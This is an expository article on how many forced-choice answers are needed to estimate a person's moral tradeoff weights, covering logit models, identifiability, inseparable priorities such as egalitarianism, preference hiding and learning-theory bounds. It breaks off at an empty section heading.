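# How many observed choices are needed to recover one person's moral tradeoffs

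## What it means to recover a person's moral tradeoffs from choices

Moral preference elicitation means asking people to choose between options in moral dilemmas and inferring from their choices how much weight they give each consideration. A dilemma might involve two patients who both need the only available kidney, or two groups of people in the path of a car. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) places the method in a broader tradition of choice surveys in economics, healthcare, marketing and transportation. The main difference is that in moral dilemmas the consequences fall on other people rather than on the person answering.

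The usual setup treats each option as a bundle of morally relevant features. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes each patient in one of its kidney questionnaires by five features: the years of life the transplant would add, the number of elderly dependents, the years already spent on the waiting list, the hours of work the patient could do afterwards, and the level of obesity. A feature's weight is how much one unit of it adds to a person's valuation of an option, and an option's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing one feature's weight by another's gives a tradeoff ratio, which is how many units of the second feature the person would give up for one unit of the first.

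None of this commits anyone to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that the same arithmetic can describe someone who holds past misbehavior against a patient, by giving that misbehavior a negative weight.

### A worked example

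Suppose a person gives weight 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent. The tradeoff ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so one dependent counts as much as five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependent. Under this person's weights, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, a difference of 0.5 in A's favor.

People find such questions hard. Flanigan and Si quote a participant in interviews about kidney allocation who faced a choice between ten years with one dependent and twenty years with none: "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In a forced choice, though, the person must pick A or B and cannot abstain or call it a tie.

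If the person applied the weights perfectly they would pick A every time. Real answers vary, even when the same person sees the same question twice, so researchers model the chance of an answer. The most common assumption is the logit choice model, which for pairs also goes by the name Bradley-Terry:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(xA − xB)))

Here xA and xB list the features of the two options, w lists the weights, and the dot means that each feature difference is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. In the example that sum is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the formula gives a 62% chance that the person chooses the extra years. In the table, the weights stay fixed and B always has one more dependent than A, while the number of extra years A would gain varies.

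| Extra years for A | Value difference | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 15 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 88% |

One can derive the formula by assuming that a random disturbance shifts the person's valuation of each option on each occasion, and that the person picks the option with the higher resulting value. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) sets up the problem this way for disturbances of many shapes. If the difference between the two disturbances follows a logistic distribution, the result is the logit model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the similar Thurstone-Mosteller model. With no disturbance, the person always picks the option they value more. In the logit model, the value difference equals the logarithm of the odds, so each extra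 year multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 1.11, and each extra dependent on A's side would multiply them by about 1.65.

A weight means little without its unit. If life gained is measured in decades instead of years, its weight becomes 1.0, which is larger than the 0.5 for a dependent, though the person's priorities have not changed. The overall scale of the weights also matters. Doubling both weights still makes a dependent worth five years of life, but it raises the chance of choosing A in the example from 62% to 73%. The scale therefore describes how consistently the person follows their own priorities, and choices alone cannot show whether a larger scale comes from stronger concern or less noise.

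### Who wants such estimates

Organ allocation is the most developed case. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US system for matching donor organs to patients, asked people in the transplant community to compare attributes of kidney candidates two at a time. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part, grading each comparison on a scale from 1 to 9. The network turned their grades into attribute weights, with medical urgency weighted most and short transport distance least. The weights were meant to inform a points system that would rank every candidate by one composite score. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, has since directed a pause in the system's development until the network deals with organs going to patients out of sequence, according to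 the agency's update *A Year in Review* (2026).

An exercise like this produces weights for a group. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) estimated separate weights for each participant from roughly 40 questions each, then combined them into an objective for heart-transplant policy. The features they weighted were outcomes of the whole allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list, rather than traits of individual patients.

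People disagree about which features should count at all, so their tradeoffs need to be recovered one person at a time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. One would place "a little bit higher value on the life that is supporting other lives". Others thought that dependents were medically irrelevant, or that counting them was unfair to people without children. Averaging a weight of 0.5 with a weight of zero gives 0.25, which describes neither person. A simple sum of features can also misrepresent people. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, so a model that adds 0.5 for each dependent would be wrong for them.

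*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) brought the method to a mass audience through a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. A session has 13 dilemmas covering nine dimensions, including age, gender, the number of lives and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. At the end, the site shows visitors a summary of their own choices beside those of other users. The researchers wanted the data to compare populations, and short sessions from millions of people are enough for that. The personal summary is less reliable, because a session contains only two dilemmas built specifically around each of six dimensions, including age, plus one dilemma drawn at random. The other three dimensions vary in the background.

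Personal AI assistants are a newer reason to estimate a person's moral tradeoffs. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It can edit files, spend money and contact outside services before its user sees any result. The user is absent when cost conflicts with thoroughness, or convenience with someone else's privacy, so the agent needs some estimate of what the user would choose. A survey, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), treats personalization as crucial for resolving tradeoffs when an assistant plans tasks. Most of these tradeoffs are far from life and death, but the estimation problem has the same form.

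### Predicting choices and estimating weights

"Recovering" a person's tradeoffs can mean predicting their other choices or estimating the weights behind those choices. An assistant that has to act as its user would have needs the predictions, while a committee that intends to write weights into a public scoring rule needs the weights themselves. Ge and colleagues measure the first by prediction error, the share of other choices predicted incorrectly from the inferred weights, and the second by weight error, the distance between the inferred weights and the true ones.

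For the first measure, Ge and colleagues count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the choice the person's true weights favor, regardless of noise in the person's actual answer. An experimenter usually has only the answers. Judged against those, even predictions from the true weights would be wrong 38% of the time on the example question, because that is how often the person picks the patient with the dependent. A model that predicts 75% of someone's answers may therefore be poor or nearly ideal, depending on how noisy the person's answers are.

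Estimating a person's weights is harder than predicting their choices, because quite different weights can lead to the same choices. Suppose a dependent is worth five extra years to the person in the example, but a researcher infers seven. The researcher then predicts the person's answers to 20 new questions, which set one dependent against each whole number of extra years from 1 to 20. The true and inferred weights favor opposite patients only at six years, though the true weights produce a tie at five and the inferred weights produce one at seven. The researcher therefore predicts the opposite choice on only one of the 20 questions, even though the inferred ratio is 40% too high.

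That one mistake also does little damage. Six years are worth 0.6 to this person and the dependent 0.5, so choosing the dependent loses 0.1, the value of a single year. This loss, measured by the person's true weights, is called regret. Flanigan and Si report both regret and weight error in their simulations. They prove that if the weights sum to one, the features are on a scale from zero to one, and the errors in the weights add up to at most ε, then the average regret is at most 2ε. However, average regret can be low even when the errors in the weights are large. Flanigan and Si add that weight error matters in itself when someone reads the weights as a statement of what the person finds important.

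Ge and colleagues give an extreme example of the gap between predicting choices and recovering tradeoffs. In every question, one patient has both more years to gain and more dependents. Anyone who counts at least one of these features in a patient's favor and neither against, and who answers without noise, picks that patient every time. A researcher can predict all of these choices in advance, but even ten thousand of them would not show whether the person cares only about years, only about dependents, or about both.

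Noise can help the researcher here if its shape is known. Under the logit model, the person in the example picks a patient with ten extra years and one extra dependent 82% of the time, and a patient with twenty extra years and one extra dependent 92% of the time. Those percentages correspond to value differences of 1.5 and 2.5, so ten years must be worth 1.0 and the dependent 0.5. Ge and colleagues make the general point that a structured noise model adds information to every answer. However, the recovered weights are only as good as the assumed curve, and measuring a frequency such as 82% at all closely takes many repetitions.

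### What the number of answers depends on

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. For example, the weight on dependents is not identifiable if both patients in every question have the same number of dependents. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to achieve a particular goal with a stated accuracy and confidence, such as an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the lopsided questionnaire above, prediction requires no observed answers, but no finite number of answers is enough to recover the weights.

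The number of choices needed to recover a person's tradeoffs depends on how many features there are, how noisy the answers are, which questions the researcher asks, and what the researcher already knows about other people.

The number of features determines how many tradeoff ratios there are to learn. Two features have one ratio between them. The five features in the questionnaire by Boerstler and colleagues have four independent ratios, which all have to be estimated from a handful of answers.

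Noise in a person's answers can greatly increase the number of choices needed. Suppose a researcher knows that a person values one dependent at either five years or fifteen, and asks them to choose between ten extra years and one dependent. Without noise, one answer is enough to identify the ratio. If the person instead answers according to a logit model with weight 0.1 on each year, they pick the extra years 62% of the time if their ratio is five and 38% of the time if it is fifteen. Each answer then shifts the odds between the two ratios by a factor of only 1.65, and 38% of answers favor the wrong one. If repeated answers are independent, it takes about 25 of them, on average, before the evidence favors the true ratio by 20 to 1.

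Choosing questions well makes up for some of that loss. If a noise-free person's ratio could lie anywhere between zero and twenty years, asking about ten years halves the range whichever way they answer. Each later question can use the midpoint of the remaining range, so four answers narrow the ratio to a band 1.25 years wide. This is the simplest form of adaptive questioning, or active learning, in which each question is chosen based on the answers so far. If four questions were picked at random, the answers to all of them might be predictable in advance.

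Knowledge of other people can substitute for answers that a person has not given or can no longer give. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use population data to infer what treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Some critics objected that such a prediction would not be based on anything specific to the patient. In response, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a predictor that would use a language model further trained on the individual's own data.

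## What no number of choices can reveal

When two different sets of weights would produce the same answers to every question on a questionnaire, a researcher can't tell which set a person holds by collecting more of their answers or drawing on other people's. The weights are then not identifiable, and the researcher needs a different kind of data. This can happen in several ways even with one-off dilemmas, and behavior that unfolds over many steps adds other ambiguities.

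### Strong values or consistent answers

In the kidney example, doubling both weights raised the chance of choosing the extra years from 62% to 73%. Halving the random disturbance in the person's judgments would do the same, because the chance of each answer depends only on the value difference divided by the size of the disturbance.

Szép (2022), in *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models*, does the same calculation for normally distributed noise. Multiplying every weight by a number k, and the variance of the noise by k², leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention. Many fix the noise at a standard size and measure the weights relative to it, while Flanigan and Si make the weights sum to one and let the noise vary. Both conventions give the same tradeoff ratios for a person.

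Two people's fitted weights can't be compared directly, because their size also depends on how consistently each person answers. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.5 per dependent, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.6. Both of Ben's weights are larger, but that may be only because he answers more consistently. Ana would give up five years of life gained for a dependent, and Ben would give up three. We can conclude that Ben values dependents less than Ana does relative to years, but not which of them cares more about dependents in absolute terms.

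Averaging fitted weights has the same problem. Suppose a third person, Cal, would trade one dependent for one year. If Cal answers consistently and both his fitted weights are 0.4, averaging them with Ana's gives 0.25 for a year and 0.45 for a dependent, or 1.8 years per dependent. If Cal has the same priorities but answers erratically, both his weights might be 0.05, and the average implies 3.7 years per dependent, about double the earlier ratio, although neither person's priorities have changed.

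Response times can remove part of the confusion. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) discusses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other, and then chooses. If the researcher ignores the times, the linear version of this model reduces to the logit model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a simple version with one term for strength of preference and another for caution. If v is the value difference in A's favor and a is the height of the barrier, the standard formulas are:

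P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A person with v = 0.5 and a = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and so does a person with v = 0.25 and a = 2. Their choices look alike, but the first takes 0.9 time units on average and the second takes 3.7. The times show that the first person has the stronger preference and the second is more cautious.

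The two people are still not fully comparable, because the formulas again fix the noise in the evidence at one unit. Doubling the strength of preference, the barrier and the noise together changes neither the choices nor the response times. In practice, the recorded time also includes the time a person needs to take in the question, which can be long for a moral dilemma. *Preference Learning with Response Time* treats this time as a separate quantity.

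Without response times, a researcher can learn very little about how a person deliberates. Szép examined a published model of Swiss travelers' route choices that represents deliberation as a series of steps in which earlier impressions fade. The fitted model had some memory loss and 112 steps. A version with no memory loss and only about ten steps produced choice probabilities within one percentage point of the fitted model's for 3,373 of 3,492 data points.

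### Questions without a tradeoff

Ge and colleagues prove that no method can recover a person's weights from noise-free answers to lopsided questions, in which one patient is better on every feature. Suppose one person cares only about years and another cares only about dependents. If weights must sum to one, theirs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie 1.41 apart. Both people answer every lopsided question the same way, so the researcher has no basis for giving them different estimates. Any single estimate must be at least 0.71 away from one person's true weights.

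If a person's choices are noisy, the same questions can be informative, provided we know how the chance of choosing an option depends on how strongly the person prefers it. In the earlier example, choice frequencies of 82% and 92% were enough to calculate a ratio of five years per dependent. This works only if the questions vary the features separately and the person sometimes chooses the option they value less, which a perfectly consistent person never does.

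A normal curve and a logistic curve look almost the same on a graph, but choosing the wrong one can change the estimated tradeoff by more than 40%. With the normal curve, the same two frequencies correspond to value differences of 0.91 and 1.43. Ten years account for the gap of 0.53, which leaves 0.38 for the dependent, so the ratio is 7.2 years instead of the five given by the logistic curve.

Sampling error distorts the estimate even more. If the person answers the first question 100 times, the observed frequency will typically miss the true one by about four percentage points. If it came out at 78% instead of 82%, and the second frequency were measured perfectly, the estimated value of a dependent would be a quarter of a year.

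A question with a real tradeoff avoids most of this. When the choice is between five extra years and one dependent, the person in the example picks each patient half the time. Ge and colleagues assume only that swapping the two options swaps their probabilities, so a 50% split means equal value, whatever the shape of the curve. The researcher can then get the ratio from the person's indifference point without knowing how the noise behaves elsewhere. Real tradeoffs also work when answers have no noise, because each answer rules out some of the remaining weights. Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher who is free to design the questions can recover the weights to any desired accuracy this way.

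Response times may help here too, by reducing the dependence on an assumed curve. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes earlier work showing that researchers can use the distribution of response times to learn which option a person prefers, with weaker assumptions about noise than choices alone require. Predicting how often the person will choose an option in a new question still requires stricter assumptions.

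### Features that move together or never appear

Suppose that in every question, each extra year of life comes with the ability to work two more hours a week. One person values a year at 0.1 and an hour at nothing, another values a year at nothing and an hour at 0.05, and a third values a year at 0.06 and an hour at 0.02. For all three, an extra year with its two hours is worth 0.1, so they have the same chance of giving each answer. Knowing the noise curve does not help tell them apart, because the value differences between the options are the same for all three.

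The researcher can still predict these people's choices well as long as years and hours rise and fall together, but the predictions fail when one changes without the other. If patient A would gain ten more years than patient B but the same number of working hours, the first person picks A 73% of the time and the second is indifferent.

Features that almost always move together cause a milder version of the problem. Ge and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights for a broad class of noise models, including the logit model. Their bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that summarizes how the two options' features differ across all the questions. This eigenvalue measures how much the questions vary along the combination of features that varies least. It is zero when two features move together perfectly, and the bound then places no limit on the error in their separate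 weights. If two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.98, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.02, compared with 1 for uncorrelated features, so the researcher needs 50 times as many answers for the same guarantee.

Designers can fix this by including questions that break the pattern, such as one about a patient who would gain many years but could not work. This isn't always possible, because some combinations are hard to believe. A question about a 90-year-old who stands to gain 40 years of life would separate age from years gained, but people may not take it seriously.

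A feature that is missing from the questionnaire can be harder to notice. If the person guesses it from the listed features, its influence ends up in their weights. For example, a questionnaire might list dependents but not age. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.2 to having a dependent and 0.03 to each year of youth, and assumes that a patient with a dependent is ten years younger than one without. The researcher will infer a weight of 0.2 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.5 for the dependent. That weight predicts the person's answers but overstates how much the person values a dependent when both patients' ages are known. If the person makes no such assumption, the answers contain no information about age.

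According to Szép, one basic assumption of standard choice models is that choices result directly from the features the researcher observes. The researcher can make this assumption more plausible by stating a missing feature and varying it, or by telling people that the two patients do not differ on it. To find out which features are missing, the researcher needs another kind of data, such as people's explanations of their answers.

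Choices can fail to reveal motives in the same way. Szép studied whether drivers would join a scheme in which they occasionally take a slower route to reduce congestion for everyone. One driver might join out of concern for others. Another might think it unfair to benefit from other drivers' detours without taking any. Both say yes, but only the second has a reason to lose interest if the scheme offers its members no shared benefit. To separate such motives, Szép presented the scheme to some people as a personal sacrifice and to others as a joint effort that benefits everyone in the long run, and also gave them a standard questionnaire about their moral values.

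### Values about a whole policy

Some moral views concern a pattern of decisions. A person may want each group to receive a fair share of the available kidneys, or want nobody to do too badly in the long run. Flanigan and Si call any standard by which a person ranks whole policies a *priority*. A priority is separable if a person can apply it to one case without knowing how the policy handles other cases. Favoring family members is separable, but egalitarianism is not, because who is worst off depends on what everyone received in other cases.

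In the central example, each of two equally useful goods must go to either a relative of the person answering or a stranger. Suppose the person is mostly egalitarian, with weight 0.9 on an equal split and 0.1 on family. There are four possible policies.

| Policy | Egalitarian score | Family score | Overall value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| First to the relative, second to the stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
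| First to the stranger, second to the relative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher now asks who should get the first good, and does not mention the second. If the stranger will get the second good, giving the first to the relative raises the egalitarian score by 1. If the relative will get the second good, giving them the first as well lowers the score by 1. The person has to combine these conflicting results into a single answer.

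Flanigan and Si allow for different ways of doing this. A person might average over all the policies that could be in the background, or might focus on the largest gain. The crucial requirement is that the person treats all background policies alike, so that only the list of gains and losses matters, not which policy produced each one. With four policies, the list for the relative contains two gains of 1 and two losses of 1, and the list for the stranger is the same. Egalitarianism therefore supports both recipients equally, and its contribution cancels out.

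Only family remains, and it favors the relative by 0.5 regardless of where the other good goes. Multiplying this by family's weight of 0.1 gives a value difference of 0.05. Suppose the person answers consistently enough that this difference leads them to pick the relative 73% of the time. Someone who cares only about family has a value difference of 0.5, and also picks the relative 73% of the time if their answers are ten times as noisy. The researcher cannot observe the noise separately, so they cannot tell the two people apart.

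The general result, Theorem 3.3, covers *perfectly inseparable* priorities, those that in every question yield equal and opposite verdicts across two equally large halves of the background policies. Removing such priorities from a person's values and rescaling the rest changes only the apparent noise in the person's answers. By Corollary 3.5, the weight on a perfectly inseparable priority could therefore be anything from zero up to, but not including, one. Unlimited answers to every possible question of this kind would not narrow this range, even if the researcher knew in advance that the person might be egalitarian.

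In the example, a standard method fits the answers perfectly but wrongly implies that the person cares only about family, and the fit gives the researcher no reason to suspect an error. The resulting policy gives both goods to the relative. It is worth 0.10 by the person's own weights, while an equal split is worth 0.95, so the regret is 0.85. The worst possible policy, giving both goods to the stranger, has a regret of 0.95. The more egalitarian the person is, the closer the inferred policy comes to being the worst one.

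Priorities that do show up in the answers can also mislead the researcher. Flanigan and Si consider a person who cares only about proportions and wants the first recipient to get slightly more than half, say 55%. Under their scoring formula, giving the first good to this recipient gains 0.6 if the other recipient gets the second good, and loses 0.4 if the first recipient gets both. The average is positive, so the person leans toward the first recipient, and the same holds for the second good. A researcher who assumes separable values then infers that the person wants to give this recipient everything, although the person prefers an even split to either extreme.

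The theorem's reach depends on how people handle the missing background. Treating all policies alike is a strong assumption because it gives absurd policies the same weight as likely ones. A person might instead picture the system as it is today. If the egalitarian in the example assumes that the stranger will get the second good, they favor the relative by 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Their egalitarianism now affects the answer, but to the researcher it looks like intense loyalty to family. So even with the assumption relaxed, the researcher would still need to know which background the person had in mind.

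Exact cancellation also requires considerable symmetry. Flanigan and Si prove it for egalitarianism when two recipients benefit equally from two equally likely goods. For larger groups, they prove the weaker result that, under mild conditions, the egalitarian verdict on every question depends on the background. They construct similar small examples of exact cancellation for proportionality and for equal treatment, the view that people who differ only in a protected characteristic should get the same decision. The theorem therefore shows that a large part of a person's values can disappear completely. How often this happens in realistic questionnaires is an open question. The paper's simulations do not address it because they use only separable priorities.

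Under this model, stating the background would solve the problem in the two-person example. The person favors the relative by 0.95 when told that the stranger will get the second good, and favors the stranger by 0.85 when told that the relative will get it. Half the sum of these figures is 0.9, the weight on equality, and half the difference is 0.05, the contribution of family. The researcher still observes both figures only relative to the noise, but their ratio is enough to recover the weights.

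When there are thousands of decisions, nobody can list the whole background, so asking people to compare the overall results of different policies is more practical. Zilberstein and colleagues did something like this in their heart-transplant survey when they asked about outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list.

Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to describe their priorities in their own words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This should help with priorities that are detectable in the answers, because the researcher can interpret each answer correctly. But if priorities are perfectly inseparable, single-case comparisons can't identify their weights even after the person has named them. Translating the person's words into a formula is also often ambiguous. "Save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in as many cases as possible, or it could be a rule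 that a policy must never break.

### People who hide their motives

So far we have assumed that the person is trying to answer truthfully, but people sometimes choose so that others cannot tell what they care about. Szép gives the example of a politician who must cut one of several welfare programs and has an incentive to pick the one whose beneficiaries the public cannot easily identify.

In *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021) model this as a tradeoff between getting what one wants and keeping an onlooker uncertain. The person imagines that the onlooker will see the choice and use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the person's weights. Each option gets a bonus of γ times the uncertainty the onlooker would have left. The number γ measures how much the person wants to hide, and the uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which is highest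 when all possibilities seem equally likely.

For example, suppose patient A would gain 20 more years than patient B, and B has one more dependent. The person puts a weight of 0.1 on each year and 2.0 on a dependent, so they value the two patients equally. The onlooker knows the weight on years but thinks the weight on a dependent is equally likely to be 2.0 or zero. Choosing B would make the onlooker 81% sure that the person counts dependents, while choosing A would make the onlooker only 64% sure that the person does not. Choosing A therefore leaves the onlooker more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.65 compared with 0.49 for B. With γ = 3, this difference gives A an advantage of about 0.5, so the person picks A 62% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher who doesn't know about the hiding would infer that a dependent is worth 15 years to this person, when the true figure is 20.

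Szép used simulations to test whether a researcher could undo the distortion. In the main simulation, 500 artificial people each made 15 choices among three options, with true weights of 1 and 2 on two features. Fitting a model that ignored hiding gave biased estimates, and the bias grew with γ. Fitting a model that included the correct form of hiding recovered both weights and γ without noticeable bias, though the estimates became less certain as γ increased. The weights therefore remain identifiable, in the strict sense, under this kind of hiding.

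Ignoring the hiding did more harm in simulations where people believed the onlooker remembered their earlier choices. Such a person can offset a revealing answer with later ones. In these simulations, the model that ignored hiding gave more biased estimates as the number of choices per person increased, while its reported uncertainty shrank.

The recovery succeeded under favorable conditions. The researcher knew which weights the person thought the onlooker considered possible and how the person expected the onlooker to reason. All 500 simulated people also had the same weights, so the estimates drew on 7,500 choices. The result therefore does not show that 15 answers would be enough to detect hiding in one real person. The simulated people were also hiding from an onlooker and ignored the researcher. Szép notes that someone who wanted to mislead the researcher would need a different strategy.

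There is still little evidence that real people hide their preferences this way. Chorus and colleagues ran a laboratory game to test whether participants could hide their preferences effectively when given an incentive, and Szép reports that participants did try to hide them. Such a game can show that people are capable of hiding their preferences, but not how often they do so unprompted in a moral questionnaire.

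Outright deception is a worse problem than obfuscation. If a person gives no weight to dependents but answers every question as if one dependent were worth five years, their choices will look the same as those of someone who sincerely holds that view. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need choices from a setting where the person has less reason to pretend, such as an anonymous survey. A difference between the person's public and anonymous answers would be evidence of deception, provided the person believes the survey is anonymous.

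## Mathematical results on how many choices are needed

Suppose none of these obstacles applies, so the person answers sincerely, values each option as a sum of known features, and sees questions that vary every feature separately. The number of answers needed then depends mostly on how noisy the answers are and who picks the questions. Below, m is the number of features and n is the number of answers.

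### When almost any answers fit

A perfect fit to a handful of answers is weak evidence about a person's weights. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) studied devices that sort items into two classes by a weighted sum, and counted how many of the possible sortings some set of weights could reproduce. The same count applies to forced choices, because a person's weights sort the questions into those where A scores higher and those where B does.

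With two features, we can plot the weights on a plane, with the weight on years on one axis and the weight on dependents on the other. Each question corresponds to a line through the origin that separates the weights favoring A from those favoring B. Thirteen questions give 13 lines, which cut the plane into 26 wedges, and all the weights inside a wedge produce the same answers. Of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible ways to answer the 13 questions, only 26 fit any weights.

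More features leave much more room. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one question at a time. The boundary of the new question splits some of the existing regions in two and misses the rest. The number it splits equals the number of regions that the old boundaries mark out on the new boundary itself, which has one dimension fewer. If C(n, m) is the number of answer patterns that some weights fit, then:

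C(n + 1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1)

Solving this shows that the share of all possible answer patterns that can be fitted perfectly by some set of weights equals the chance of getting fewer than m heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With nine features and 13 questions, that is the chance of fewer than nine heads in 12 tosses, or 93%. With five features and 13 questions, it is 19%.

| Questions | Patterns that fit, five features | Patterns that fit, nine features |
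| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 13 | 19% | 93% |
| 20 | 1% | 32% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 1.2% |

The share is exactly one half when there are twice as many questions as features. These figures allow negative weights and assume that the questions are in general position, meaning that the feature differences in any m of them are linearly independent. Fewer patterns fit when questions repeat the same contrast.

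If a visitor answered 13 questions in general position by tossing a coin, nine weights could explain every answer with 93% probability. The Moral Machine's 13 dilemmas cover nine dimensions but repeat contrasts, so 93% is only an upper limit there.

Cover also asked how often some weights that fit all the earlier answers predict A on a new question while others predict B. If every pattern of answers that some weights can fit is equally likely, his argument gives 87% for nine features and 38% for five features after 13 answers. After 50 answers, these figures fall to 18% and 8%.

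### Why the best estimate can be infinite

Researchers usually estimate logit weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable. This method fails when some set of weights fits every answer.

Suppose the person in the kidney example answers four questions, choosing between one dependent and 2, 4, 6 or 8 extra years. They choose the dependent in the first two and the years in the last two. With weights of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per dependent, the logit model gives this set of answers a probability of 9%. Multiplying both weights by 10 raises it to 48%, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 99.99%. Scaling both weights up further always raises the probability, so no finite set of weights is best. The answers don't determine the ratio of the weights either, since anything between four and six years per dependent fits.

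Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, cite Albert and Anderson's theorem that a finite estimate exists only if the answers overlap, meaning that every possible set of weights gets at least one answer wrong. They work out when to expect overlap if the features are normally distributed and m and n are large. If the answers are coin tosses, the threshold is two answers per feature, as in Cover's result. The threshold rises as the answers follow the person's weights more closely, and it grows without limit as the noise disappears.

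A perfectly consistent person's answers never yield a finite estimate, however many questions they answer. The answers can still determine the person's tradeoff ratios very precisely, but not the scale.

In practice, a researcher can't tell from a perfect fit whether someone is consistent. In *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) checked whether each person's choices in four survey datasets could be fit perfectly by some set of weights. They treat the share of people with a perfect fit as an upper bound on the share who might be choosing without noise. Their results suggest that the choice of questions affects how many people have a perfect fit.

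### Predicting a consistent person's choices

Predicting noise-free answers takes comparatively few questions. Ge and colleagues apply a standard result from learning theory to show that, if the questions come at random from some fixed source, the number needed is of the order

(m + log(1/δ))/ε

Here ε is the prediction error the researcher will accept and δ is the chance of failing to achieve it.

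Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate sets of weights and discards each one as soon as it mispredicts an answer. A candidate that mispredicts 10% of questions remains after n answers with probability 0.9ⁿ. After 94 answers, the expected number of such candidates left is below 0.05, so the chance that any remain is below 5%. For candidates that mispredict 5% of questions, reaching the same threshold takes 194 answers, about twice as many, which is why the formula contains 1/ε.

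Real weights can take infinitely many values, but Cover's count shows that many of them give the same answers to a finite set of questions. With n questions, the number of distinct answer patterns that m weights can produce grows roughly like n to the power m − 1, far slower than 2ⁿ. The number of answers needed to eliminate bad candidates depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it grows roughly in proportion to m.

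For five features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 80 answers. The true number could be several times larger or smaller because the formula leaves out a constant. The formula is more useful for comparisons. Halving ε doubles the number of answers needed, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it by only a fifth. The guarantee covers only new questions from the same source.

### Learning from noisy answers

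Noise changes the relation between answers and accuracy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze maximum likelihood for the logit model. They were interested in how companies train language models on people's comparisons of answers, but the result holds for any options described by features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

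typical error in a value difference ≤ C · √((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated value difference between each question's two options, taken over the questions asked. C is a constant, and γ depends on how predictable the person's answers can be.

The error shrinks like 1/√n because the random errors in n answers partly cancel when averaged. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers, compared with twice as many in the noise-free prediction problem. The error also grows with m, because noise can shift the estimate in m independent directions.

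A small error in value differences implies a small error in the weights only if the questions vary in every direction, which is the eigenvalue condition from the previous section. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.25, the weight error is at most twice the error in value differences. The broader version by Ge and colleagues holds for any noise curve whose logarithm bends downward by at least a fixed amount over the relevant range.

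The constant γ can make the guarantee very weak. Zhu and colleagues set it to 1/(2 + e⁻ᶻ + eᶻ), where z is the cap on feature size times the cap on weight size. This equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance of the preferred answer when the value difference is z. γ is 0.105 at z = 2 and 0.0066 at z = 5. The number of answers needed for the guarantee scales with 1/γ², so raising z from 2 to 5 multiplies it by about 250. The increase is this large because nearly certain answers carry little information, and the bound has to cover the case where every answer is nearly certain.

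Even an accurate estimate can lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options where choosing the one with the highest estimated value has an expected regret of at least 0.1, no matter how many answers the researcher collects. This happens when the data contain few comparisons involving some option. Its estimated value may then be far too high, so choosing the highest estimate means choosing that option. They show that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate fixes this, and regret in their example then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

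### Near-ties

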